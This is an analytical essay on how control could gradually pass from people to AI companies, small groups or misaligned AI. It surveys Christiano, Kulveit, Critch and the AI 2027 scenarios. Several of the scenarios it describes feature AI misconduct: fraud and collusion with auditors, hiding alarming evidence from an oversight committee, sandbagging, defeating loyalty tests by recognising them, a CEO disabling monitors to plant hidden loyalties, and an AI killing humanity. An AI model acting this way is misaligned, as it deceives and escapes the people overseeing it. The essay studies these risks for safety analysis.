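# Gradual loss of control through the economic and political entrenchment of AI companies

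## The scenario and the terms it uses

Gradual loss of control is a scenario in which people lose the ability to steer or stop AI-run systems over several years, without a coup or any other single decisive event. In one version, the central role belongs to the companies that build AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They grow rich as AI automates production and spend some of the money on politics, and governments come to depend on their systems so heavily that restraining the companies becomes too damaging. Writers on AI risk usually contrast gradual loss of control with a sudden takeover, in which one very capable AI system escapes its developers and quickly overpowers everyone else.

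### Five steps

The company version is a chain of causes:

1. Automated production raises growth. Machines take over factories, warehouses and construction, and then the design of new machines. A shortage of workers no longer limits how fast output can expand, because each factory can supply parts for the next.
2. AI companies gain wealth and lobbying power. Money that employers used to pay in wages goes to the owners of the AI systems. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on how AI shifts power between people, companies and states, argues that economic power concentrates even while productivity rises if workers have no say in the systems and no share in the gains. Its list of the ways companies influence a state includes lobbying, political donations, private ownership of infrastructure such as cloud computing, and regulatory capture, in which a regulator or legislature comes to serve the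 industry it is meant to oversee.
3. Protest and regulation fail. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Legislators hesitate to restrain companies that fund campaigns and run public services, and the technology changes faster than agencies can write rules for it.
4. Rivalry with China makes stopping look dangerous. A government that slows its own companies cannot be sure that Beijing will slow Chinese ones, so officials who might otherwise regulate come to see restraint as a military and economic risk.
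5. Governments and companies delegate more decisions until nobody can reverse course. Each handover saves time or money and is easy to justify by itself. Meanwhile the staff who knew how to do the work leave, and the systems grow too complicated for anyone left to check.

In practice the steps would overlap. Rivalry can speed up investment from the start, and AI systems that decide what to build and finance accelerate the boom further. Domestic competition also encourages delegation to AI. Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, expects companies to adopt AI managers for fear of losing out to firms that already have, and political parties to use AI to choose candidates and policies because the parties that do so will win.

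The chain of events is set in the United States. In China, the Communist Party already restricts independent lobbying and public protest, so the steps about company influence and failed resistance would have to happen differently. A European country that buys its AI from American companies could become dependent on firms that its voters and regulators have less power over than American ones do.

### Christiano's 2021 story

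Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), published a short story in 2021 that contains most of this chain. At the start of the story, machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. AI systems design the robots, and others decide where to invest, using forecasts and audits that AI systems also produce. Investors rush to put money in because they fear missing out, and they cannot tell whether they are in a bubble. The American defence establishment has no idea what a war would now look like. Its top policy priority is for the boom to go as fast in the United States as in China, because a lag of even a few years might make the United States irrelevant.

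Then people stop understanding what they own. The automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories, and nobody can say why one robot design is better than another. So people judge the systems by results they can measure: the company pays its shareholders, the products sell, American cities stay safe in war games, and savings accounts grow. At first this goes wrong in visible ways. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that never existed. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications that would have revealed it. Engineers fix each failure by measuring more. They penalise fraud that comes to light later, audit the auditors, and add cameras and satellites. The fixes work, but they train the systems to aim at keeping trouble out of the reports, which coincides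 with preventing trouble only as long as people can check independently.

Regulation partly survives in the story. In some fields the rules don't change and people work around them, in others corruption is endemic, and in others regulators adopt policies pushed by lobbyists who use machine learning. Chief executives mainly decide what to delegate, and they sound well informed because AI assistants supply their talking points. People could still shut everything down at this stage, but no country could do it alone without accepting military irrelevance, and AI systems can produce good forecasts of what would happen if America stopped and China did not. It also isn't obvious that stopping would be wise, because people have beautiful new homes and are healthier and happier by every measure they have. Watchdogs keep raising alarms, which lead to real changes until nobody can tell true alarms from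 false ones.

At the end of Christiano's scenario, machines disable the sensors, seize data centres, and stop or kill the people who try to intervene. The experts in the scenario are not surprised, because by then no one has had a workable way to prevent this for some time.

Christiano's story fully covers growth, rivalry and delegation, but it says little about how wealth becomes political influence. It mentions lobbyists only briefly, the profits seem to reach a great many people, and AI companies never appear as a political force of their own. The story also leaves out blocked protest. Some characters are frightened and complain, but nobody marches, strikes or votes against the machines and loses. Most people are content, and those who aren't can't show what is wrong or face being the only ones to stop. Proof that protest still works would therefore do little to count against this story,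 though it would count against a scenario in which the public resists and fails.

In Christiano's story, alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these, which measures how far it is from his central guess, not how likely it is to happen. He thought people would probably have much longer to solve the problems. In the story, a slightly strange world starts changing beyond human comprehension within about three years. He found that a bit fast and guessed it could take three to thirty. He also doubted that a real society would function so well for so long, and could easily imagine it breaking down much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud and theft everywhere.

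A common objection is that a slow takeover leaves time for several AI systems with different goals to emerge and treat one another as the main threat. One reader raised it after 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, retold a related scenario of Christiano's in 2022. Christiano had already answered a version of it in 2021. He said that the systems would compete all the time, much as the marketing systems of two burger chains would, but that many of them could still do better in a world where humans were deceived. This answer is coherent, but it assumes that deceiving humans benefits most of the competitors at once.

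In the workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world where AI systems run warehouses, data centres and investment firms before anything bad happens. He calls this the single most likely scenario resulting in catastrophe, a claim that compares it with other catastrophic scenarios but does not estimate how likely catastrophe is overall.

### Whose control, over what?

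"Loss of control" has no agreed definition. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares the definitions in research and policy documents. They differ on how capable an AI system must be to cause loss of control, whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether they could ever get it back. Stix and colleagues grade scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). This scheme works best for events with a recognisable beginning, and they excluded human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature".

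For the slow scenario, it is more useful to start by defining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to choose goals that are within reach but would not come about by themselves, and then to meet them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and nobody can control a fair lottery by hoping to win. Having resources is not enough either, since a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook stays hungry. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. If automated systems disrupt the ways people get what they want, people have lost control, regardless of who or what benefits.

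Chin and colleagues name four requirements for control, which fit Christiano's story rather well. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety. The parts of the system must also pursue goals that fit the overall one. The people in Christiano's story can set goals almost to the end. Their sensing fails first, because machines build the instruments and write the reports. Their capacity to act shrinks as the automated economy outpaces them. Throughout, the machines aim for clean reports rather than the safety people want.

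Control is also always held by someone in particular, so Chin and colleagues keep asking who has it and at what level. Suppose a company's AI obeys every instruction from its executives, and the executives use it to make themselves indispensable to the government. The executives control the AI and have more control over their surroundings than before. Voters have less, although nothing has malfunctioned. An engineer who cannot shut down a program and a citizen who cannot change how an AI-run economy treats its people have lost control of different things. A technical fix for the engineer's problem may not help the citizen, whose loss matters most in the gradual scenario.

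Sudden and gradual loss of control differ in how they happen as much as in how fast. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden loss as the work of a single competent AI system following a fairly direct path to disaster. Gradual loss involves many systems and people, feedback between them, and no intention to cause harm. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the essay that prompted Christiano to post his story, likewise describes humanity dying out with no single human or machine as the cause. Gradual loss is difficult to prevent because, in Chin's account, it starts with AI that is good at many tasks, which is what customers want. Most of the precautions therefore have to come later, in how society uses the AI.

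"Gradual" describes how people lose the power to intervene, and the harm that follows may come at any speed. Chin gives the example of the Flash Crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values within half an hour, before prices rebounded. Traders had spent years handing the market over to fast algorithms before the crash. Christiano's scenario also ends abruptly after a slow loss of control.

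### Disempowerment, entrenchment and delegation

Disempowerment means being unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, whose 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* gave the slow scenario its usual name, distinguish two forms. People suffer relative disempowerment if they stay well off but lose their influence, and absolute disempowerment if they can no longer secure basic needs. For most of Christiano's story, people live comfortably while moving toward relative disempowerment. Chin's pathway leads to absolute disempowerment, because AI displaces people from paid work and they cannot afford what they need to survive. The distinction affects how soon anyone would object, since hunger is hard to overlook but voters whose incomes are rising may not notice that elections no longer decide much.

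A company is entrenched when the economy and the state depend on it so heavily that removing or restraining it would do more harm than governments will accept. A government might keep every legal power to break up an AI company and never use it, because hospitals, tax offices and the army run on that company's systems. It could still restrain the company if it became willing to accept the harm. The point of no return comes later, and after it people could no longer take back control even if most of them wanted to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that governments may be unable to tell when they reach this point.

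Delegation is giving an AI system a decision that a person used to make, whether or not a person still signs it off. An official who approves an AI system's purchasing plan without the means to judge it, and so without a real ability to refuse it, has delegated the purchase, just as Christiano's chief executives have delegated their strategy. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* uses the term "soft surrender" for the cumulative result when people hand over decisions because AI is convenient, profitable or too complex to supervise closely, in steps too small to cause alarm. As Christiano says, delegation is not harmful in itself. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could still take over, and people are safe because they waited to delegate until they had good reason to be confident that the systems would not try.

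### Four positions and five questions

There are four competing views of where this leads. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions drift out of human control without anyone intending it, because they gradually stop needing people. A second view is that control passes to a small group of people or to misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, is a well-known example. Advocates of racing hold that rivalry with China requires faster delegation to AI, since a country that holds back would lose its freedom of action to Beijing. Sceptics of the scenario expect public resistance and competition between companies to stop the process long before it becomes irreversible.

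They part on five questions:

- Who gets the wealth from automated production? If competition passes most of it to customers, or governments tax it, AI companies may never have the means to dominate politics.
- What does lobbying achieve? Companies can spend a great deal and still lose, and a law they wanted may have passed for other reasons.
- What do security arguments achieve? Fear of China could lead a government to hand decisions to AI, or to take a firmer grip on the companies that make it.
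- Can the public still resist? Strikes depend on employers needing workers, while votes and protests depend on officials having something to fear from ignoring them.
- Can people recover control once they have lost it? If they can, at a bearable price, the earlier steps describe a costly mistake. If they cannot, even a small chance of completing the chain would be a strong reason to act early.

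## The view that institutions drift out of human control without anyone intending it

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper behind the first of the four views, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe economies and governments that gradually stop needing people. They expect institutions that don't need people to stop serving them, even if no AI system rebels and no executive wants power. The argument took a while to spread beyond specialists. CBS News introduced it to a general American audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

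It consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They do it for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy (explicit control). Institutions also need people in order to function, and so have to keep them fed, trained and fairly content (implicit alignment).
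3. AI that replaces human work and thought weakens both, so what institutions produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, such as selling addictive products. AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively than human staff do.
5. Institutions affect one another, so a drifting economy can pull the state along with it, and the reverse.
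6. If they all drift together, people end up disempowered. At the extreme they cannot keep themselves alive, which Kulveit and colleagues call an existential catastrophe.

### Why usefulness might matter more than votes

Most people would say that elections and courts keep their government from neglecting them. Kulveit and colleagues look at how those institutions depend on people's cooperation. A law against shooting demonstrators works because police officers follow it. A president who ignored an election result would still need civil servants to come to work and taxpayers to keep paying. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit summarised the core of the argument by writing that civilisation serves people, so far as it does, mostly because "humans are extremely useful to various social systems". This effect is hard to notice because it has always been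 present.

Some historical evidence supports this view. For most of history, ordinary people had almost no say over their rulers, and liberal democracy arrived at roughly the time when industrial states began to need their citizens as skilled workers. But this evidence is limited because it comes from a single transition, during which much else changed.

Usefulness can't be the whole explanation, though. Enslaved people were extremely useful to plantation owners but gained little power from it, because law and violence stopped them from withholding their work. Pensioners do little paid work and cost a lot, yet many democratic governments treat them rather well, partly because they vote. A defender of the argument can reply that working people keep the system running in which pensioners vote, and that elections have not yet been tested in a country where nearly everyone is in the pensioners'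 position. That reply is fair, but votes and laws still have more force of their own than Kulveit's one-sentence version allows.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the argument's assumption that institutions serve people well enough today for complaints and corrections to get through. If they don't, the later steps of the argument need rethinking, as do any remedies that rely on those corrections. Starting conditions also vary by country. Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out, so more of whatever influence they have comes from the Party's need for workers and soldiers. Automation would leave them with fewer other means of influence than Americans or Europeans.

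### How the economy stops needing workers

Companies need workers, so they pay wages. Workers spend the wages, so companies make what workers want to buy. This cycle does much to keep a market economy serving human needs, and it weakens when a smaller fraction of national income goes to workers (the labour share).

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reduce the use of human workers. A haulage firm that keeps its dispatchers out of loyalty has higher costs than a rival that has replaced them, and it loses contracts. AI labour is also easier to scale. Training a radiologist takes many years and produces one radiologist, while a developer that has trained an AI system can run thousands of copies for the price of the computing power. Students avoid professions that they expect machines to take over, and employers and investors put their money into AI instead of training people, so the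 expectation itself helps put human workers further behind.

The damage to skills can begin while companies still need them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes employers who save money immediately by giving junior work to AI, but cut off their own supply of experienced staff. Its evidence comes mainly from software, where AI output was still uneven and people still had to check and maintain it. The wider social consequences are a forecast. If AI improves fast enough, employers may never need the experts they failed to train. That would solve the employers' problem but worsen the one Kulveit describes, because fewer people would be left who could tell whether the AI was doing the job properly.

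AI could displace workers gradually or suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how companies combine people and machines, has two cases. In one, companies continuously reduce the human share of their workforce as AI improves. In the other, the economy has already split into machine-only and human-only companies, and a small improvement in AI can wipe out the human-only companies all at once. Voters would find a sudden collapse much harder to overlook. The gradual scenario therefore best fits an economy where most employers use a mix of people and AI that shifts over time.

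As wages shrink, workers also become less important as customers. Companies increasingly make things for one another and for the owners of capital, such as chips, power stations and more factories. National output can still grow quickly, so the usual statistics would not show a problem.

### How the state stops needing citizens

A government that relies on income tax has a selfish reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if most revenue came from AI companies instead, officials would have less reason to invest in the population or give way to its demands. They compare this to a rentier state, which is funded mainly by a resource such as oil and so depends less on taxing its citizens.

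*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, repeats the comparison, using Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and asserts that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies. The main thing citizens there lack is a say in how their country is run. The analogy therefore fits relative disempowerment, where people stay comfortable but lose their influence, better than it fits destitution. The pattern is also not inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

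Automation could make a state even less dependent on its people than oil revenue does. An oil-rich ruler still needs human soldiers and police, who may have family among the protesters and sometimes refuse orders. Automated security forces would remove that check and the need to keep soldiers loyal. An oil state also needs human clerks and judges. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to take on more of the work of drafting, interpreting and applying the law, until the law changes too fast and becomes too complicated for citizens to follow without an AI system's help. Citizens would still have their legal rights but would find them harder to use.

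European countries that buy their AI from American companies could lose tax revenue from wages as AI replaces workers, while much of the profit from AI, and the tax on it, would go to the United States.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes culture drifting in a similar way. Ideas, art and customs used to spread only through human minds, so they had to appeal to people and could not do too much harm to those who adopted them. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and keep people company, and over time they may create culture largely for one another. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, adds that people will probably compete with users of AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If those users produce work faster but it fits human values less well, they could still win, and culture would shift even though the work was still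 published under human names.

### How economic and political power feed each other

People normally use one institution to correct another. When companies treat workers badly, voters ask the state to step in, and when the state misbehaves, newspapers and businesses push back. Kulveit and colleagues think the drift would be so hard to contain because the correcting institution would be drifting too, and the one it needs to correct would have influence over it.

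The economist Luigi Zingales described part of this loop in 2017, before modern AI. He argued that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to acquire political power, which it can then use to protect its market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, applies this idea to the companies that control chips, computing power and models. Barnett expects AI companies to also use their own systems to persuade the public that development should continue, and mentions a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site meant to discredit its critics.

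An invented company, Brackwater, shows how one turn of the loop might go. Brackwater sells AI that runs back offices. In its third year, the AI takes over the work of 100,000 clerks who earned $60,000 each, a total of $6 billion. Their employers pay Brackwater $2.5 billion and save the other $3.5 billion, and Brackwater makes a profit of $1 billion. Suppose the clerks used to pay a quarter of their wages, or $1.5 billion, in tax. Even if the employers keep their entire saving as profit, federal corporation tax at 21% on that saving and on Brackwater's profit raises only about $0.95 billion. The treasury collects over half a billion dollars less, 100,000 people need help, and companies supply a larger share of the remaining revenue.

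Brackwater puts $40 million of its profit into politics. Some of it pays lobbyists, who sincerely argue that fifty different sets of state rules on automated decisions would hold back a valuable technology, and some pays for advertisements about shorter queues and cheaper insurance. Congress passes a law that overrides the state rules. Nobody has taken a bribe, and the law may be a good one. The law cuts Brackwater's legal costs and lets it operate in several states that had kept it out, and the next year's profit is $1.5 billion.

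The clerks have meanwhile become a political problem, and the government responds decently, with a monthly payment. Falling revenue has left the benefits agency short of staff, so it hires Brackwater, the lowest bidder, to assess claims. People who used to bargain with an employer now depend on a legislature, which depends on Brackwater for tax revenue and to get the benefit payments out on time. When a senator proposes doubling the company's tax, colleagues ask what will happen to the payments if Brackwater drops the contract. The company starts its next year with more money, a more favorable law and a customer that cannot easily leave.

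Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution shifts the burden to the state. Taxing AI and sharing out the money would make up for lost wages, but people would then depend on the state's willingness to keep doing it, at a time when it needs its citizens less each year. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that people living on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could advance only by persuading the government to give their group more. He said many of them would therefore become something like full-time activists, and might eventually have to compete with simulated beings, which could seem more sympathetic and need far fewer resources each.

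The loop grows only if each cycle brings a company more power than it loses to rivals, taxes and public anger. A competitor could undercut Brackwater and pass the savings on to customers, or voters could punish the senators who backed the law. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect pressure in one direction, but they do not estimate how strong the loop is, so their argument does not show how far institutions would move before something stopped them.

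### Critch's production web

Four years earlier, Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* had described a similar drift among companies. In its scenario, technology firms sell software that can manage a business. The software does nearly all of managers' work, and companies that hold back from using it fall behind. Highly automated firms in construction, materials, property and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, start trading mainly with each other. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years, most of its firms have replaced all their workers, who receive very generous retirement packages, and sell excellent goods at very low prices.

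In this scenario, people recognize the problem late. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts can do little under American competition law, which mainly covers harm to consumers, because consumers are better off than ever. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines do not need.

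Critch then changes the details of the scenario, but the ending stays the same. In one variant, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules then attract the business and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Among companies, competition keeps the process going by replacing whoever is slow. Shutting down one company or one AI system would therefore change little.

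One admiring reader pointed out that the story depends on unusually efficient markets. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers sometimes reject a change. Both would slow the production web and could give governments time to act, though they would not remove the pressure.

### Would aligned companies starve their own shareholders?

Christiano's more basic objection, in his reply to Critch, was that competition explains why companies produce and reinvest as much as they can, but not what happens to the proceeds. A company whose AI truly served its shareholders would also automate fully and produce as efficiently as possible, he argued, but it would then give them what they wanted, presumably including food. If oxygen were running out, the AI would work as hard to secure oxygen for them as it did to secure electricity. Well before that, an automated chief executive serving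 the shareholders would explain to the board where things were heading.

Critch answered that the board would have stopped holding those meetings. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly and the directors correct its course. Then they notice that the check-ins make the company sluggish, and they tell it to manage without them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. They tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to slow down too, but the boards fail to strike a deal, and competition law is one of the obstacles. Critch also thought it dangerous to treat alignment as all or nothing. A number very close to one is not one: 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. (As a model of a company this is too gloomy, since it assumes that no error ever gets corrected.)

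Christiano argued that an AI system is clearly misaligned if it keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want, and that alignment research is supposed to prevent this. He also doubted that caring about people would cost a company much. He estimated that if everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one owner reinvests only 95%, that owner's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the loss is smaller, at a little under a third. Generous owners would therefore lose their share very slowly, and ordinary taxes already move more than that from savers to spenders.

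Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that a few large states have the power to force companies to slow down, and that honest AI advisers would tell those states' leaders that everyone, including the leaders, was about to die. Critch was not reassured, and put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures progressively giving up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single system.

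Christiano is right on the narrower point that competition between companies that faithfully serve their shareholders does not starve those shareholders without some further failure. The production web requires either AI systems that drift once nobody is checking them or owners who knowingly accept the drift. Whether owners would accept it depends largely on how much work checking takes, which neither man could measure. If a small team can review an automated chief executive in a few days, few boards would gain much by skipping the review. If a proper review takes months and rivals skip it, Critch's description of boards looks realistic.

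But Christiano's defence protects only shareholders. A former clerk with no shares and no wages has no claim on even a perfectly aligned company and has to rely on the state, where Kulveit and colleagues expect problems to arise. If that happens, most people lose control but some keep it, which Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is better described as concentration of power.

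### Short-sighted government as a cause

Companies hand over decisions to AI because their rivals do. A benefits agency has no rivals of that kind, so something else must explain why the state would drift out of human control. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) attributes this drift to the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slow dangers. The paper is set around 2049, in a world with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work.

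In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select news to attract attention make every week's outrage look urgent. Officials who have to respond at once find human deliberation too slow, so they let AI systems allocate funding. A health ministry may know that preventing a pandemic saves more lives than responding to one and still cut prevention, because nobody notices the outbreaks it prevents. The experts on prevention leave or move to emergency work. After some years, the ministry has nobody left who could challenge an AI recommendation, and the systems keep pursuing the goals officials first gave them, even if the public has since changed its mind. Formal rights of appeal can make this worse, because people see their objections recorded and may not notice that the reviewers are also AI systems and that almost no objection succeeds.

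This adds to Kulveit's argument by explaining why officials might delegate even where no company lobbies them and no foreign rival threatens. It would apply to European ministries as well as American ones. It fits China less well, since the Party controls much of the news and faces no competitive elections, though Chinese officials also have reasons to focus first on problems their superiors can see.

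Sahoo's forecasts deserve less weight than the mechanism. They come from a simulation in which an institution's ability to question AI decisions shrinks by up to 8% a year through delegation, and by another 9% when nobody uses it. At both rates together, it halves in under four years. Simulated institutions that start with less than full delegation pass the point of no return after about 18 years, or about 25 with rights of appeal and similar safeguards. But Sahoo assumes the decline, because the basic equation has no term for hiring or training and so the ability can never rise. Governments sometimes rebuild lost expertise, often after a scandal or a disaster, when public attention makes it hard for them not to.

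## The view that control passes to a few people or to misaligned AI systems

In Critch's production web, nobody ends up in control. Other writers expect similar economic and political changes, with automation cutting wages and governments coming to depend on AI companies, but they think control will pass either to a few executives or officials whose AI systems obey them or to misaligned AI.

### How a few people could end up in charge

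Large projects have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that AI workers would remove the need to recruit so many people and convince them that the project is acceptable. It describes three ways this could concentrate power. A group might seize an institution outright, for example with military robots that secretly obey the group. A company might grow so rich that governments mostly cater to it. Or people might lose the ability to tell what is happening, because the AI systems that advise them favour the companies that built those systems. Each of these makes the others easier, and 80,000 Hours worries most about the combination.

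In its invented scenario, a company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. The American government puts all the country's AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president then proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would lead to a collapse and put China ahead, and the proposal fails. Citizens' own AI advisers, most of which come from the two merging companies, tell them the merger is good for the country. By 2035 the economy has tripled, and Apex's executives could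 take over the council openly but don't, because every major decision already goes their way.

Much of this could happen to Brackwater, the invented company in the account of drift. The difference is that Apex's AI systems covertly favour Apex, and outsiders' weaker models cannot detect this. The scenario therefore assumes that AI serves its maker fairly faithfully. It also assumes that AI has replaced many of the employees who might have noticed and objected.

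AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario in which control could pass to one man. In July 2027, the CEO of a company called OpenBrain expects the government to push him aside once officials grasp what his AI can do. He wonders whether he could make the company's systems secretly loyal to him. He lacks the technical skill, and asking an engineer would mean proposing something close to treason. But AI now does most of the company's research, and he has access to an unmonitored copy that never refuses a request. It tells him that a team of copies could do it if he disabled some monitors and opened some databases. He gets the missing permissions from a few submissive employees by pretending to investigate spies. In August the copies retrain OpenBrain's systems on doctored data, and the next model appears to follow the company's rules but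 is secretly loyal to him.

The government then sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access, but each model passes its loyalty to him on to its successor. In 2028 the AI and the committee persuade the president to hand rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The rivals are suspicious and insist on testing the AI for hidden loyalties, but it passes because it recognises the tests and can hack the equipment. It also writes his speeches and nudges social media in his favour. A politician close to him wins the presidency and appoints him as an adviser, and he holds the real power while the president remains head of state in name.

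Members of the team estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a company head uses AI to become dictator, if AI does not take over by itself. The overall chance is therefore lower, at 1% to 10% for someone who thinks an AI takeover is as likely as not. These estimates cover only chief executives acting alone, and the team would go higher if it counted small groups. The estimates are guesses, and the tenfold spread among colleagues who wrote the scenario together suggests they are not very firm.

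The story also requires that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check which goals a system has, since a test would then expose the plot. AI Futures Project admits the tension between these assumptions and thinks the first may well be false. One company must also be clearly ahead, because rivals with equally strong systems would be hard to fool or overpower. I think the most plausible part of the story is that the company automates the work of its own staff. Without that automation, the man would have to recruit a team of engineers, any of whom could go to the press.

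In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how a similar outcome could arise without anyone plotting it. Companies stop hiring junior staff, later dismiss the ones they have, and then dismiss successively higher levels of managers until only top executives remain, directing AI systems. In their example, an AI system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the person costs. Some boards may eventually replace the executives too, though Drago and Laine call this their most speculative step.

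Money would also buy more than it does now. Rich investors struggle to hire brilliant people, who are rare, hard to recognise and often committed to work that pays badly, but anyone with enough computing power could copy a brilliant AI. Owners of capital could then get almost anything done, and people who started without capital could no longer work their way up. Drago and Laine fear a permanent aristocracy whose members owe their position to what a relative owned, or where a relative worked, before AI took over people's jobs. They assume that people will direct the AI systems, at least for a while.

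Drago and Laine's argument about governments starts from the same comparison with oil states that Kulveit and colleagues use. It is a better guide to who would hold power than to how they would treat everyone else. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the scholars Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat from the 1970s onwards. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think such rulers spend according to the threats they see to their own survival. If so, generous treatment would be less secure in an automated state than it was in Oman, because a ruler with automated police would have less to fear.

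In China, a small group already holds power. A company head would have much less opportunity to take control there than in the scenarios set in the United States, and the Party leader is the more likely candidate. Drago and Laine doubt that even the United States would pay a basic income to foreigners, so Europeans might get no share of the proceeds from AI.

### How misaligned AI could use the same opening

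AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives an AI the role that the ambitious executive has in the other story. By September 2027, Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research and runs its computer security. Researchers find signs that it is deceiving them. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been putting part of its ability into failing on purpose. The safety team wants to stop using it, but a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

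In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower takes the story to the *New York Times*. Congress sends out subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House sets up an oversight committee, and the scenario has two endings that depend on its vote. In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

The AI gets its first opportunity because people wrongly trust it. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 has access to the company's messages and emails, knows what evidence would alarm the committee, and makes sure none appears. Senior officials talk to it for hours every day. By December it could perhaps stage a coup, but people might still unplug it, so it entrenches itself through ordinary politics.

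Rivalry between the United States and China keeps either from stopping AI development. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the American public mostly supports talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while the US is winning, and he lets development continue. In 2028 Agent-5 warns American generals about terrifying new Chinese weapons, while Chinese AI systems give similar warnings in Beijing. Both governments then create special economic zones where AI plans the factories and normal rules don't apply. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month and use most of their new capacity to expand further.

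In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a shared one that is supposed to serve everybody, but the treaty is really a bargain between the two AI systems. People live in luxury on a basic income, and they trust the shared system more with each week that passes without trouble. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

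Much of this resembles what Kulveit and colleagues describe, including the leaders who only go through the motions of leading and the politicians who can no longer resist. But in *AI 2027* an AI system deliberately steers events, so shutting it down in time would have solved most of the problem, which is why one vote can decide so much. In Critch's production web, by contrast, another company would have replaced any that stopped.

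In the other ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down, the researchers prove that Agent-4 has been lying, and people keep control of the AI, but only a small committee of executives and officials holds that control. AI Futures Project later called this extreme concentration of power a less than desirable part of the ending. Centralising AI development to avoid misalignment can make rule by a few people more likely.

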